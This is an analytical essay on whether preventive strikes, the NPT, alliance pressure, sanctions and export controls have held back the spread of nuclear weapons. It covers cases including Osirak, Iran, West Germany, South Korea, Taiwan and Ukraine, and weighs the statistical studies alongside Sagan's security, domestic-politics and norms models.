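Supporters of preventive strikes argue that a state needs nuclear facilities to build a nuclear weapon, and that bombing destroys those facilities. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, cited in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025), the June 2025 strikes on Iran knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the three sites they hit. Israel also destroyed a secret reactor in Syria in September 2007, and Syria never rebuilt it.

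Opponents answer that an attack convinces a government that only a finished weapon will protect it, and leads it to hide its next plants better. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the supreme leader, said in October 2025 that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister. Libya's experience in 2011 had already given Iranian hard-liners a similar argument.

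Iraq is the best test because its archives and scientists became available after its defeat. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor at Tuwaitha, before it started up. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards and was poorly suited to making plutonium. The presence of French technicians would also have made secret production difficult. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

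Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the strike on its reactor, but had not made a determined effort to build a bomb. After the strike, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret enrichment programme, and its staff grew from hundreds to thousands. Inspectors could have monitored the destroyed reactor, but they missed the secret programme that the strike helped to start.

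Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's reactor gained time, but by 1991 Iraq's weapons programme was larger and better hidden. This doesn't prove that the strike brought Iraq closer to a bomb. Iraq still had none by then, and nobody knows what Saddam would have done with a working reactor and more trained staff. The programme ended because Iraq lost a war and inspectors then dismantled what bombing had missed.

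Unlike Iraq in 1981, Iran already had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs. The strikes in June 2025 destroyed far more equipment than Israel did at Osirak, but they also ended regular inspection of that uranium. Before then, inspectors could have noticed if Iran had started to move it or enrich it further. The attackers can repeat the bombing for as long as they are willing to, and the Institute for Science and International Security has named Pickaxe Mountain as a place where Iran might rebuild.

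A government can deter an attack without a nuclear weapon, and trying to build one can expose it to attack. The United States held back from attacking North Korea in 1994, when it had at most one or two crude devices, largely because North Korea could devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery. Iran has no comparable threat with which to deter the United States, and there is no public evidence that it has decided to build a weapon. If it did decide to, it would be most exposed to attack in the months before the weapon was ready. American and Israeli leaders would have to judge whether those months had begun, and without inspectors they could more easily misjudge.

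## Did the treaty restrain states, or did restrained states join it?

The secret work in Iraq, North Korea and Iran shows that joining the NPT does not stop every government from seeking a bomb. But most members have never tried to build one. The treaty may have held some of them back, or they may have joined because they already did not want one.

### Forecasts and outcomes

People who credit the treaty often point out that forecasters expected more nuclear-armed states than the nine that exist. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* begins with Kennedy's 1963 warning, in which he spoke of a "possibility" and not a prediction. Potter cites a 1957 US intelligence estimate that named ten leading candidates, and Asterisk cites the CIA's estimate after India's 1974 test.

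| Forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, 1957 | Ten leading candidates, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, with a Swedish bomb in about 1961 | None of these three built one |
| McNamara's study, 1963 | Eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973 | Two of the eight, China and Israel, had it by then |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Possibly 15 to 25 armed states in the 1970s | Eight at most by the end of 1979, counting India's test device and South Africa's first |
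| CIA, after India's test | Ten more countries had the means and the motive | Three more built weapons: South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea |

These forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. Some were closer to lists of countries that could build a bomb than predictions that they would. The British politician Denis Healey had only a handful of cases to generalise from when he wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted doing so.

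American analysts were also more accurate than the famous warnings suggest. The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2021) examined close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions, made between 1957 and 1966, and found that nearly 80 percent of the testable ones were right. He counted an assessment as right if analysts gave an event better than even odds and it happened in the stated period, or if they gave it worse than even odds and it did not. The *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* lists accuracy rates of 39 percent in 1957, 56 percent in 1958, 92 percent in 1960 and 85 percent in 1963, the year of Kennedy's warning.

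In the 1950s, the analysts repeatedly and wrongly expected seven countries to seek the bomb: Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany. Their assessments of these countries became much more accurate from 1960 onwards, eight years before the NPT opened for signature. Much of the restraint was therefore visible before the treaty existed. The treaty may still have helped, since many of the assessments covered the next ten years, which included the treaty's first years.

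### How many states tried?

The number of states that gave up on nuclear weapons depends on whether we count those that only explored the option or just those that launched a programme. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists 31 states that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one, and ten that acquired weapons they could deliver. The ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa. On these figures, 14 states explored the option and went no further, and seven more launched programmes that never produced a weapon. The count of programmes is uncertain, because another research centre's summary of the paper gives 16.

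Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for “Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation”*, instead date the start of a programme to the year when the country's top leader authorised it. If the government kept that decision secret, they use the year when its nuclear activities noticeably increased.

| Researchers | What they count | States |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Schmidt, cited by Potter | Any nuclear weapons activity | 36 |
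| Bleek | At least exploring a weapons programme | 31 |
| Jo and Gartzke | Having a weapons programme | 21 |
| Bleek | Launching a weapons programme | 17 or 16 |
| Bleek | Acquiring deliverable weapons | 10 |

Jo and Gartzke's list includes Sweden from 1946 to 1969, although no Swedish government decided to build a bomb, and Argentina from 1976 to 1990, although there is little evidence that it wanted one. The list leaves out Egypt, because it never obtained the large reactors it needed for plutonium, and Australia, because its work was part of a British programme. It also leaves out Libya, which an earlier list by the scholar Ariel Levite described as still trying to get a bomb. The codebook dates the start of Yugoslavia's programme to 1948 in one line and 1953 a few lines later.

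These choices can change the result of a test of the treaty by making it look more effective than it was. Sweden ratified the NPT in January 1970, so dating the end of its programme to 1969 makes the programme seem to stop just as Sweden joined. The government had ended the plans in 1966. Leaving out Libya removes a member that spent years buying weapons technology.

Some findings hold up better than others when researchers change the list. Miller used dates of nuclear pursuit compiled by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way. With Bleek's dates, the share of correct American assessments fell only to 75 percent, and the improvement after 1960 remained.

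### The selection effect

Governments choose whether to join the treaty, and one that wants a bomb has good reason to stay out. Members and non-members can therefore differ greatly in how often they seek weapons, even if the treaty does nothing. Researchers call this a selection effect, and it distorts simple comparisons of the two groups.

Suppose that ten out of 100 states want a bomb. The other 90 join the treaty, the ten stay out, and five of them start weapons programmes. Half of the non-members and none of the members have then pursued weapons, although the treaty didn't change any state's plans.

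Now suppose that 30 states want a bomb. Their allies press 20 of them into joining the treaty, and fear of inspections and sanctions keeps those 20 from starting programmes. The other ten stay out, and five of them start programmes. This time the treaty has restrained 20 states, but the figures are the same as before: 90 members with no programmes, and ten non-members, five of which have programmes.

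To tell whether the treaty restrained its members or attracted states that were already restrained, researchers would need to know what each government wanted when it joined. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that governments have every reason to look uninterested in the bomb, whatever they are planning. A government with no plans to build one can also attract suspicion. Assigning countries to the treaty at random would solve the problem, because members and nonmembers would then want the bomb equally often on average, but this has never been done.

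There is good evidence that many states joined because they had little to give up. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when countries joined between 1968 and 2000. According to Potter, they found that countries joined sooner if they were fairly safe, or if a bomb would have been technically or economically difficult for them. Etel Solingen studied nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most of those that decided to stay non-nuclear did so before ratifying the treaty. Sweden, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil also decided against nuclear weapons before they ratified it.

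The selection effect can also make the treaty look worse than it is. Libya, for example, joined under Soviet pressure while it still wanted a bomb. If outside pressure brings in many such governments, members will pursue weapons more often than if only willing states had joined.

### What the statistical studies found

Researchers try to reduce this problem by comparing countries that are alike in other ways. They usually treat each country in each year as a separate observation, called a country-year. They then use a regression, which estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding other measured factors constant.

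CSIS cites several studies, including Singh and Way's from 2004, that link nuclear programmes to a country's rivalries and military disputes. These links matter for a test of the treaty's effect because a country with a dangerous neighbour may be both slower to join and more likely to want a bomb.

Jo and Gartzke also needed to separate states that could not build a bomb from those that chose not to. They scored each country from zero to seven for every year between 1939 and 2002, with one point for each resource a weapons programme needs, such as uranium, chemical engineers or enough electricity. The measures are crude. For example, a country gets the point for metallurgy if it produces steel or aluminium, which is weak evidence that it can shape plutonium.

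Jo and Gartzke (2007) found that treaty members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons. They argued that the treaty discourages programmes but also spreads nuclear technology, which makes a bomb easier to build. In an earlier study, Bleek found that signing the treaty made no difference to whether a state started a programme, but that members that did start one were less likely to finish it.

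Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu later counted 13 statistical studies of the question. Six found less proliferation among treaty members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies all draw on the same short history and many of the same countries, so they are not independent, and their near-even split is not an estimate of the treaty's chance of working. A study can also miss a real effect because so few states have pursued the bomb.

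### Matching similar states

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address the selection effect more directly. They first estimated how likely each state was to ratify the NPT, based on its measurable characteristics. They then matched country-years inside the treaty with country-years outside it that were otherwise very similar, including in their estimated likelihood of ratifying. If that likelihood reflects how much a government wants the bomb, the governments in each pair should want it about equally, and any remaining difference between them is more likely to come from the treaty.

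Finally, they ran a regression on the matched sample and estimated that a state outside the treaty had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for a state inside it.

Small annual chances add up over time. If the chance is the same every year and does not depend on what happened in earlier years, the chance that a state pursues weapons at least once in 30 years is:

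- outside the treaty, 1 − (1 − 0.0665)^30, or about 87 percent
- inside the treaty, 1 − (1 − 0.0114)^30, or about 29 percent

Neither figure is a realistic forecast. The treaty has 186 members without recognised nuclear weapons, and if each had a 29 percent chance of pursuing the bomb within 30 years, about 54 of them would do so. Bleek counts no more than 17 programmes since the nuclear age began, and several of those started before the treaty existed.

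The calculation goes wrong partly because states differ so much. An average annual chance of 6.65 percent could mean that one state in ten has a 66.5 percent chance and the other nine have none. In that case, about 10 percent of the states would pursue weapons over 30 years, not 87 percent. A state's chance also changes with its leaders, enemies and technology. If the annual figures include years when a programme is already running, one 20-year programme counts 20 times.

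States also react to one another, as Pakistan did when India tested in 1974. The political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow studied weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that treaty members were more likely to pursue the bomb when others had recently committed more violations. He argues that governments use this record to judge whether the rules are working. Violations may also cluster for other reasons, such as a smuggling network that serves several buyers. Either way, the risk that one member will pursue the bomb is linked to what the others do.

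### How far to trust the estimate

According to the CSIS analysis, Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is the most credible statistical answer so far, but it does not prove that the treaty caused the difference. Matching can make states alike only in characteristics that researchers have measured. If members and non-members differed in some unmeasured way that affected their interest in the bomb, that difference could explain part of the apparent effect.

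Fuhrmann and Lupu tested how large such a hidden factor would have to be to reverse the direction of their result, and found that it would have to be quite large. A minor omission, such as a poor measure of wealth, is therefore less likely to explain the finding.

But a government's private decision to give up the bomb could easily have an effect that large. Once de Klerk had decided to dismantle South Africa's weapons, the country was almost certain to stop pursuing them and much more likely to join the treaty. In Sweden, too, one political choice led to both results. A statistical model can include the rivalries and alliances behind such a decision, but often not the decision itself, especially if the government kept it secret.

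Another weakness is the small number of programmes. Only a handful of treaty members are known to have pursued weapons, so reclassifying one or two cases could change the estimated effect considerably. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) argues that the dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under other reasonable dates. It adds that studies overlook prestige and bureaucratic power, both of which mattered in India.

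The result is still some evidence that the treaty restrained states, because the difference remained after Fuhrmann and Lupu compared similar countries. The size of the effect is much less certain, because private decisions to give up the bomb could account for a large part of the nearly sixfold difference, and nobody has measured those decisions well enough to say how much.

### How membership might restrain a government

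Case histories can show what officials wanted and when they changed their minds, which statistical studies usually cannot. A team led by Potter looked for signs of the treaty's influence in 13 countries and found that it had strengthened opponents of the bomb inside the governments of Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine. The treaty seemed less important in Australia, Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Yugoslavia.

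A treaty can strengthen officials who oppose the bomb. Before a country joins, they have to argue that building one is unwise. Afterwards, they can add that it is illegal and that the country could lose its foreign nuclear supplies if it breaks the treaty. Companies that run nuclear power plants also have reason to want the treaty kept, because they need fuel and parts from abroad. Maria Rost Rublee, who studied Japan and Egypt, found that treaty commitments also created offices and budgets that staff had reason to protect. Solingen, who also examined both countries, gives more weight to leaders' economic interests.

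The treaty might also restrain governments by changing what they think a respectable state does. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of the world's states engaged in nuclear weapons activities declined after 1960. They attribute this partly to a UN resolution, proposed by Ireland in 1961, that called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. In their view, states that became independent later saw remaining non-nuclear as part of being a good member of the international community. But dozens of colonies became independent in those years, and most could not have built a bomb. Adding them to the total would have lowered the share even if no government had changed its mind.

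Even a treaty that changed no government's plans could help other states judge what those plans were. Peh and Park (2026), in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, argue that a state's refusal to join warns others that it may want to keep a nuclear option, as India's did. Kaplow (2015) argues that joining any one of the many nonproliferation agreements alongside the NPT may reveal little about what a government wants, but that its record across all of them gives other countries a better idea. If this information reassures a country's neighbours, they have less reason to seek weapons themselves, although Iraq's NPT membership shows that the reassurance can be false.

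Peh and Park also propose judging the treaty by whether it exposes cheating, since it cannot enforce its own rules. By this standard, they consider the North Korean case a partial success. But exposure helps only if somebody acts on it, and their study ends with North Korea's withdrawal in 2003, so it leaves out the years when other governments knew about the danger and failed to prevent a bomb.

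The treaty may have its strongest effect on governments that inherit it. The Shah's government took Iran into the NPT, and the revolutionaries who overthrew him in 1979 were still bound by it. New leaders who want a bomb can withdraw, but that would reveal their plans long before they had one. If they stay, they have to hide the work from inspectors, which limits what they can build and buy.

This would fit Bleek's finding that members sometimes start weapons programmes but seldom finish them. CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards, and North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test. Inspections cannot fully explain that record, since defeat in war ended Iraq's programme and poor organisation held back Libya's.

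## How much did allies, sanctions and export controls hold states back?

The NPT was only one of the pressures on a government that wanted a bomb. A superpower might also promise to defend such a government, threaten to abandon it, or cut off its loans and reactor fuel. Many governments faced several of these pressures at once, so it is hard to attribute their restraint to any one of them.

### Why two rivals worked together

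In the 1950s the Soviet Union gave China technical help in developing nuclear weapons, while the United States shared weapons technology with Britain and stationed its own nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Gibbons (2021) notes that other countries, beginning with Ireland, called for a nonproliferation treaty before either superpower wanted one.

Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the superpowers changed policy because newly armed allies became hard to control. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China broke with the Soviet Union, tested a bomb in 1964 and fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. Neither superpower wanted to discipline its allies alone, because the other could then win those allies over by offering help.

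Scholars had usually described the NPT either as a cartel, in which the armed states forced their terms on the rest, or as a grand bargain that the rest accepted willingly. Coe and Vaynman think it needed both coercion and consent. Most governments preferred a world with few nuclear states and would comply if others did, but a few wanted a bomb anyway, and somebody had to stop them. Suppose a superpower loses 5 by coercing one government and gains 50 by keeping nuclear weapons rare. It would then benefit from coercing five hold-outs, but not twenty. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. They call the arrangement collusion because the superpowers reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and made certain other states bear the burden.

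West Germany was one of those states. Alberque (2017) shows that American and Soviet negotiators wrote the treaty's first two articles together so that NATO could keep its existing nuclear arrangements. In October 1966, Secretary of State Dean Rusk put off consulting West Germany about the new wording until he was sure the Soviets were serious, according to *Consultations with the FRG*, an internal American report (Moser 1967).

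The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the motive in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks the superpowers reached agreement because each could now destroy the other, and that the Soviet Union cared mainly about keeping the bomb from West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said at the time that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's test in 1974, after West Germany had signed the treaty. This fits Nuti's account better, since a government worried about nuclear weapons spreading anywhere would have objected to the test.

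The superpower rivalry also let some states escape pressure, as Pakistan did when the United States needed its help in Afghanistan. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that American nonproliferation policy became stronger after the Soviet Union collapsed, because states that resisted it could no longer play one superpower against the other.

### West Germany and the threat of abandonment

A protected state has less need for a bomb, but it can never be sure that its protector will fight. During the Cold War, 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons anyway. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy (2015) argues that a protector may therefore have to threaten to leave if its ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if the ally stops its weapons program. How well this works depends on how much the ally needs the protector's army.

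West Germany is Gerzhoy's main case. Its first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on German soil. In 1956 American newspapers reported plans to withdraw many of the troops defending Europe, and West Germany soon joined a secret project with France and Italy to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from the project after returning to power in 1958.

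The United States then offered its allies a share in a Multilateral Force, a fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several NATO countries. President Johnson's government later dropped the plan, and West German leaders again showed interest in a bomb of their own. US intelligence estimated in 1966 that West Germany could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years, according to the National Security Archive. West German conservatives feared that signing the NPT would leave the country defenceless. The American ambassador, George McGhee, considered West Germany "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world" because of the American weapons stationed there.

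Gerzhoy finds that American threats and reassurance together made West German leaders back away from nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, accepts this but asks how much reassurance an ally needs, since hundreds of thousands of American troops had not been enough. He argues that West Germany did not see the pressure coming because the United States had no reputation for punishing nuclear weapons programmes until the 1970s.

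Threatening to abandon an ally could also strengthen its desire for a bomb, if fear of abandonment is why it wants one. The threat can work only if the ally believes that giving up the bomb will make its protector stay.

American pressure also explains West Germany's earlier restraint better than it explains the country's signature of the NPT. Chancellor Kurt Kiesinger never approved the treaty, although Johnson pressed him to. Willy Brandt, who wanted better relations with the Soviet bloc, became chancellor in October 1969, and his government signed the treaty the next month.

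### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea began seeking a nuclear bomb soon after the United States moved to withdraw troops. In 1970 President Nixon announced that one of the two American divisions there would leave, cutting the force from about 61,000 troops to 40,000. President Park Chung-hee was shocked, because he had sent about 50,000 soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam and thought this would keep both divisions in place. That August, Vice President Spiro Agnew said in Seoul that all the troops would leave within five years. Park set up new weapons agencies the same year and began a secret nuclear programme in 1972. The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea had not changed, which suggests that Park judged American protection mainly by the presence of troops.

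South Korea's weapons programme depended on foreign suppliers. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and sought a Canadian research reactor of the type that had supplied plutonium for India's test. The United States examined such purchases more closely after that test. American diplomats warned South Korea that buying the French plant would endanger its access to American reactors and loans and its wider partnership with the United States. They also pressed France and Canada. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

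Suspicions about South Korea returned when President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops, a plan he suspended in 1979. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982.

Taiwan started its programme after China's first test in 1964. It bought a Canadian reactor of the same type as India's, then began building a reprocessing laboratory to separate plutonium. In 1976, under American pressure, it promised to give up reprocessing, and the next year the United States made it dismantle the equipment. But its scientists resumed the work in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was reporting to the CIA and fled to the United States in January 1988. The Reagan administration used his information to make Taiwan shut the reactor down.

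By 1980 the United States had ended its defence treaty with Taiwan and could no longer threaten to withdraw from it, but Taiwan still needed American weapons and reactor fuel. South Korea depended on American loans and technology as well as troops. Both cases are strong evidence that outside pressure can stop a programme, because both governments wanted to continue and gave way soon after specific American demands. However, neither had yet made enough plutonium for a bomb, and Taiwan had to be stopped twice. The United States might not have succeeded the second time without a well-placed spy.

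### Do sanctions work before anyone imposes them?

Sanctions did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building bombs. In a 2014 article, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Nicholas Miller argued that judging sanctions by these cases is misleading because it leaves out governments that the threat of sanctions deterred from starting. American laws passed in the late 1970s threatened to cut off aid to countries that bought enrichment or reprocessing equipment. A government that relied on American trade, aid or protection would avoid starting a programme because it had much to lose. Those that went ahead tended to have few ties to the United States, so the sanctions it then imposed could not hurt them much.

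If ten governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters seven of them, the United States will punish only the other three. If all three carry on, sanctions will appear to fail every time, even though the threat stopped most of the programmes. Miller found that far fewer states began programmes after the 1970s than before, and that most of those that did, such as Iran in the 1980s, had few ties to the United States.

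That decline is hard to attribute to sanctions alone, because the NPT gained members and exporters tightened their rules in the same years. American officials also pressured South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so it is unclear how much other governments learned from those cases. In a roundtable published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of historians and political scientists, Coe objects that Miller neglects the Soviet Union's part. But Miller is right that counting only imposed sanctions cannot show how many programmes the threat of sanctions prevented.

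Petrovics's *The Right Tool for the Job* examines what works once a programme exists. It covers 1945 to 2012 and compares the policies that weapons-seeking states faced with what happened to their enrichment and reprocessing plants the following year. The percentages below show how often states cut back or expanded those plants.

| Policy | Cut back: with policy / without | Expanded: with policy / without |
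|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sanctions | 6.3% / 9.1% | 16.3% / 14.4% |
| Explicit military threat | 7.7% / 8.1% | 23.1% / 14.4% |
| Armed dispute | 8.6% / 6.5% | 16.2% / 10.5% |
| Foreign aid | 5.9% / 9.2% | 12.7% / 15.7% |
| Civilian nuclear cooperation agreement | 12.2% / 5.1% | 15.5% / 14.1% |
| Limited defence agreement | 13.7% / 6.3% | 14.1% / 14.9% |

Petrovics concludes that lasting offers of cooperation restrain states better than coercion does. A threat makes a government more afraid and may make it want a bomb more, while a long-term agreement suggests that the other side means no harm. Aid that a donor can stop at any time does not provide that reassurance.

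The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The figure for military threats rests on only 26 observations, six of them followed by expansion. When Petrovics allows for the other policies a state faced at the same time, neither sanctions nor limited defence agreements have a clear effect in either direction. Armed disputes raise the odds of both expansion and cutting back. Nuclear cooperation agreements multiply the odds of cutting back by about 1.8, which would turn a 5 percent chance into roughly 9 percent.

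Even that result may partly reflect suppliers' preference for signing agreements with governments that already seem ready to give up a weapons programme. Plant closures are also a loose measure of nuclear reversal. The paper's appendix lists 13 years of cutbacks for France and 11 for Britain, neither of which was giving up its weapons, compared with three for Iran and one for North Korea.

Miller and Petrovics could both be right, since sanctions that fail to stop one government's weapons program may still deter others from starting one. But the threat of sanctions deters less if the target can trade with other countries. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says that Russia and China once supported sanctions on North Korea and Iran but now block new ones. Russia has bought weapons from both countries for its war in Ukraine, and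 China has become one of Iran's largest oil customers.

### What exporters refused to sell

The NPT allows certain equipment to be exported only under safeguards, but it does not list that equipment. In 1974 a group of exporting countries published a "trigger list" of items whose sale would require IAEA safeguards. India's nuclear test that year led the main suppliers to go further. Because France, one of them, had not joined the NPT, they set up a separate body, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its 1978 guidelines asked members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, even to buyers who accepted safeguards. The guidelines are voluntary, and each government has to write them into its own law.

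The new caution most clearly affected sales of complete plants. France gave up its sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, which left neither country with a quick way to get plutonium. Smaller parts were harder to control. A British company sold Pakistan inverters, electrical devices that control the speed of centrifuge motors, before Britain restricted their export in 1978. Pakistan's buyers then tried to get the components in Canada.

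Exporting countries usually learned which goods to control from weapons programmes that had already bought them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of its equipment legally from Western companies. In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group responded by extending its export controls to industrial goods that also have nuclear uses, such as precision machine tools.

Export controls also gave some states a reason to make the equipment themselves, as Argentina did with its enrichment plant. The physicist Scott Kemp, whom Petrovics cites, argues that technology which was exotic half a century ago is now within reach of even weak states. That is probably not true everywhere, since Libya had money and centrifuge designs but still could not build a working plant. Refusing to sell probably delays a well-organised state by some years and may stop a badly organised one altogether.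 The delay matters most if other governments use it to apply pressure, as the United States did in South Korea but largely failed to do in Pakistan.

### Ukraine and promises without an alliance

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 of its long-range nuclear warheads and more than 2,000 short-range ones were in Ukraine. The short-range warheads went to Russia by May 1992. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the long-range warheads to Russia too, in return for reactor fuel, American aid and promises about its security. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

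The United States, Britain and Russia made those promises in the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, the day Ukraine joined the NPT. They agreed to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression involving nuclear weapons. None of the three promised to fight for Ukraine, and American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because they used "guarantees" for their commitment to NATO allies.

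Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The United States and Britain called for consultations under the memorandum, but Russia refused to take part. President Vladimir Putin suggested that Ukraine's change of government that February had created a new state, toward which Russia had no obligations. In February 2022 Russia invaded the whole country. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but no troops, which was still more than the memorandum required.

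Many Ukrainians now regret giving up the warheads, and people still argue about whether Ukraine could ever have used them. Commanders in Moscow kept the launch codes, so Ukraine's leaders might have been able to prevent a launch but could not order one. Ukraine had no plant for making or servicing warheads. Its missiles could reach the United States but were poorly suited to hitting nearby parts of Russia.

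Ukraine had the factory that built many of the Soviet Union's largest missiles, engineers who had designed missile control systems, and physical possession of the warheads. Given time, its experts might have replaced the controls or reused the fissile material in new weapons. In 1993 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent because Russia would one day threaten it and no Western country would defend it.

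Mearsheimer was right about the danger, but Ukraine might not have been able to keep the weapons. It would have needed a year or more to gain control of them while its economy was collapsing. Russia and the United States both opposed this, and Russia might have attacked to prevent it. Ukraine therefore gave up a serious chance of building a deterrent rather than a deterrent that already worked. The plainer lesson for other governments is that written assurances did not stop an attack when there were no troops or joint defence plans behind them.

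### Allies in doubt

In the 1990s and 2000s, American officials worried mainly about hostile states such as Iraq and North Korea getting nuclear weapons. Now many of the states most likely to seek them are friends of the United States. *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) names six where people openly debate a nuclear option: Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine. Dalton attributes the change to growing threats from Russia, China and North Korea, and to doubts about American protection under President Trump, whose administration tends to treat allies as free riders.

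In March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland must pursue the most modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons. He was also discussing protection by French nuclear weapons, and Poland has vocally supported European nuclear cooperation, according to The Loop's *What the two-peer nuclear challenge means for NATO and European security*. France announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal, according to Ethik und Militär's *Non-proliferation in an age of nuclear weapons*.

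Polls have found for years that most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. President Lee Jae-myung has rejected the idea, but in November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for civilian use, fifty years after American diplomats fought to keep reprocessing out of the country.

Supporters of letting allies build nuclear weapons argue that armed allies could defend themselves, saving the United States money and letting it concentrate on China. Dalton answers that the United States could still be drawn into their wars, with less control over how those wars began. In 2024, for example, South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke a North Korean response that would let him declare martial law. Allies would also usually keep their weapons if the alliance ended.

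The ally would also face a dangerous wait. Dalton thinks it might need 100 or more weapons before it was reasonably safe from efforts to stop it, and those efforts could begin before its leaders had decided to build a bomb. They could be economic as well as military. China has already frozen tourism to South Korea and cut off supplies of critical minerals to Japan over disputes that mattered much less to it than either country building a nuclear weapon would.

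American law would also require sanctions, so a president would have to punish an ally or set aside a policy that the United States has followed for sixty years. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition*, had already argued that this policy was becoming less effective. Doubts about American protection weaken the policy by giving allies more reason to want a bomb and by making the threat of abandonment less effective, since an ally that expects the United States to leave anyway has less to lose by defying it. Dalton suggests that some allies may wait for the 2028 American presidential election before deciding how much that protection is worth.

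## Which domestic conditions separate the states that stopped from those that went ahead?

The threat of losing foreign loans helped persuade South Korea's government to give up its weapons program, while North Korea's government continued its own despite almost complete isolation. Political scientists have tried to explain such differences by looking at who governs a country, what they want from a bomb, and who can stop them.

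### Sagan's three models

Much of the debate starts from Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), which sets out three models. In the traditional one, the security model, a state builds a bomb when it faces a serious military threat, usually a nuclear-armed rival, and has no ally it trusts. Each new bomb threatens another state, so the Soviet Union followed the United States, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. A state gives up its weapons when the threat fades.

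Sagan accepted that this model fits most of the states that built weapons, but he objected to how scholars used it. They started from a decision, looked back for the threat that "must" have caused it, and nearly always found one. They also relied on leaders' own explanations, and leaders prefer to say they were defending the nation. The model does not easily explain why governments that faced the same danger chose differently. In the 1950s the Soviet Union threatened West Germany, Italy, Norway and Sweden at least as much as it threatened France, but of these five only France built a bomb.

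In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians want a bomb for budgets, careers or votes, and they use foreign threats to justify it. Sagan's main case is India's test in May 1974, when Indira Gandhi's government faced a recession, riots and a railway strike. Her defence minister was told of the test ten days in advance, and her foreign minister 48 hours in advance. In a poll that June, 90 percent of those who knew of the explosion said they were proud of it, and her support rose by a third. Nobody knows why she approved the test, and the poll doesn't establish that she did it to gain support. If this model is right, reversals should follow political change at home. A new government can blame the old one for the programme, the bomb's supporters may lose power, or departing rulers may fear what their successors would do with it.

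In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol, something a modern state thinks it should have, like a national airline. Charles de Gaulle wanted one so that France would still count as a great power. By the 1990s the NPT had changed what the bomb symbolized, and keeping its weapons would have associated Ukraine with Iraq and North Korea. Support among Ukrainians for keeping the weapons rose from 18 percent in May 1992 to as much as 45 percent in the summer of 1993, yet the government gave them up. Sagan grants that economic pressure was critical, but he argues that the treaty made it easier for Western governments to apply that pressure together and let Ukraine accept their money as help in keeping a promise.

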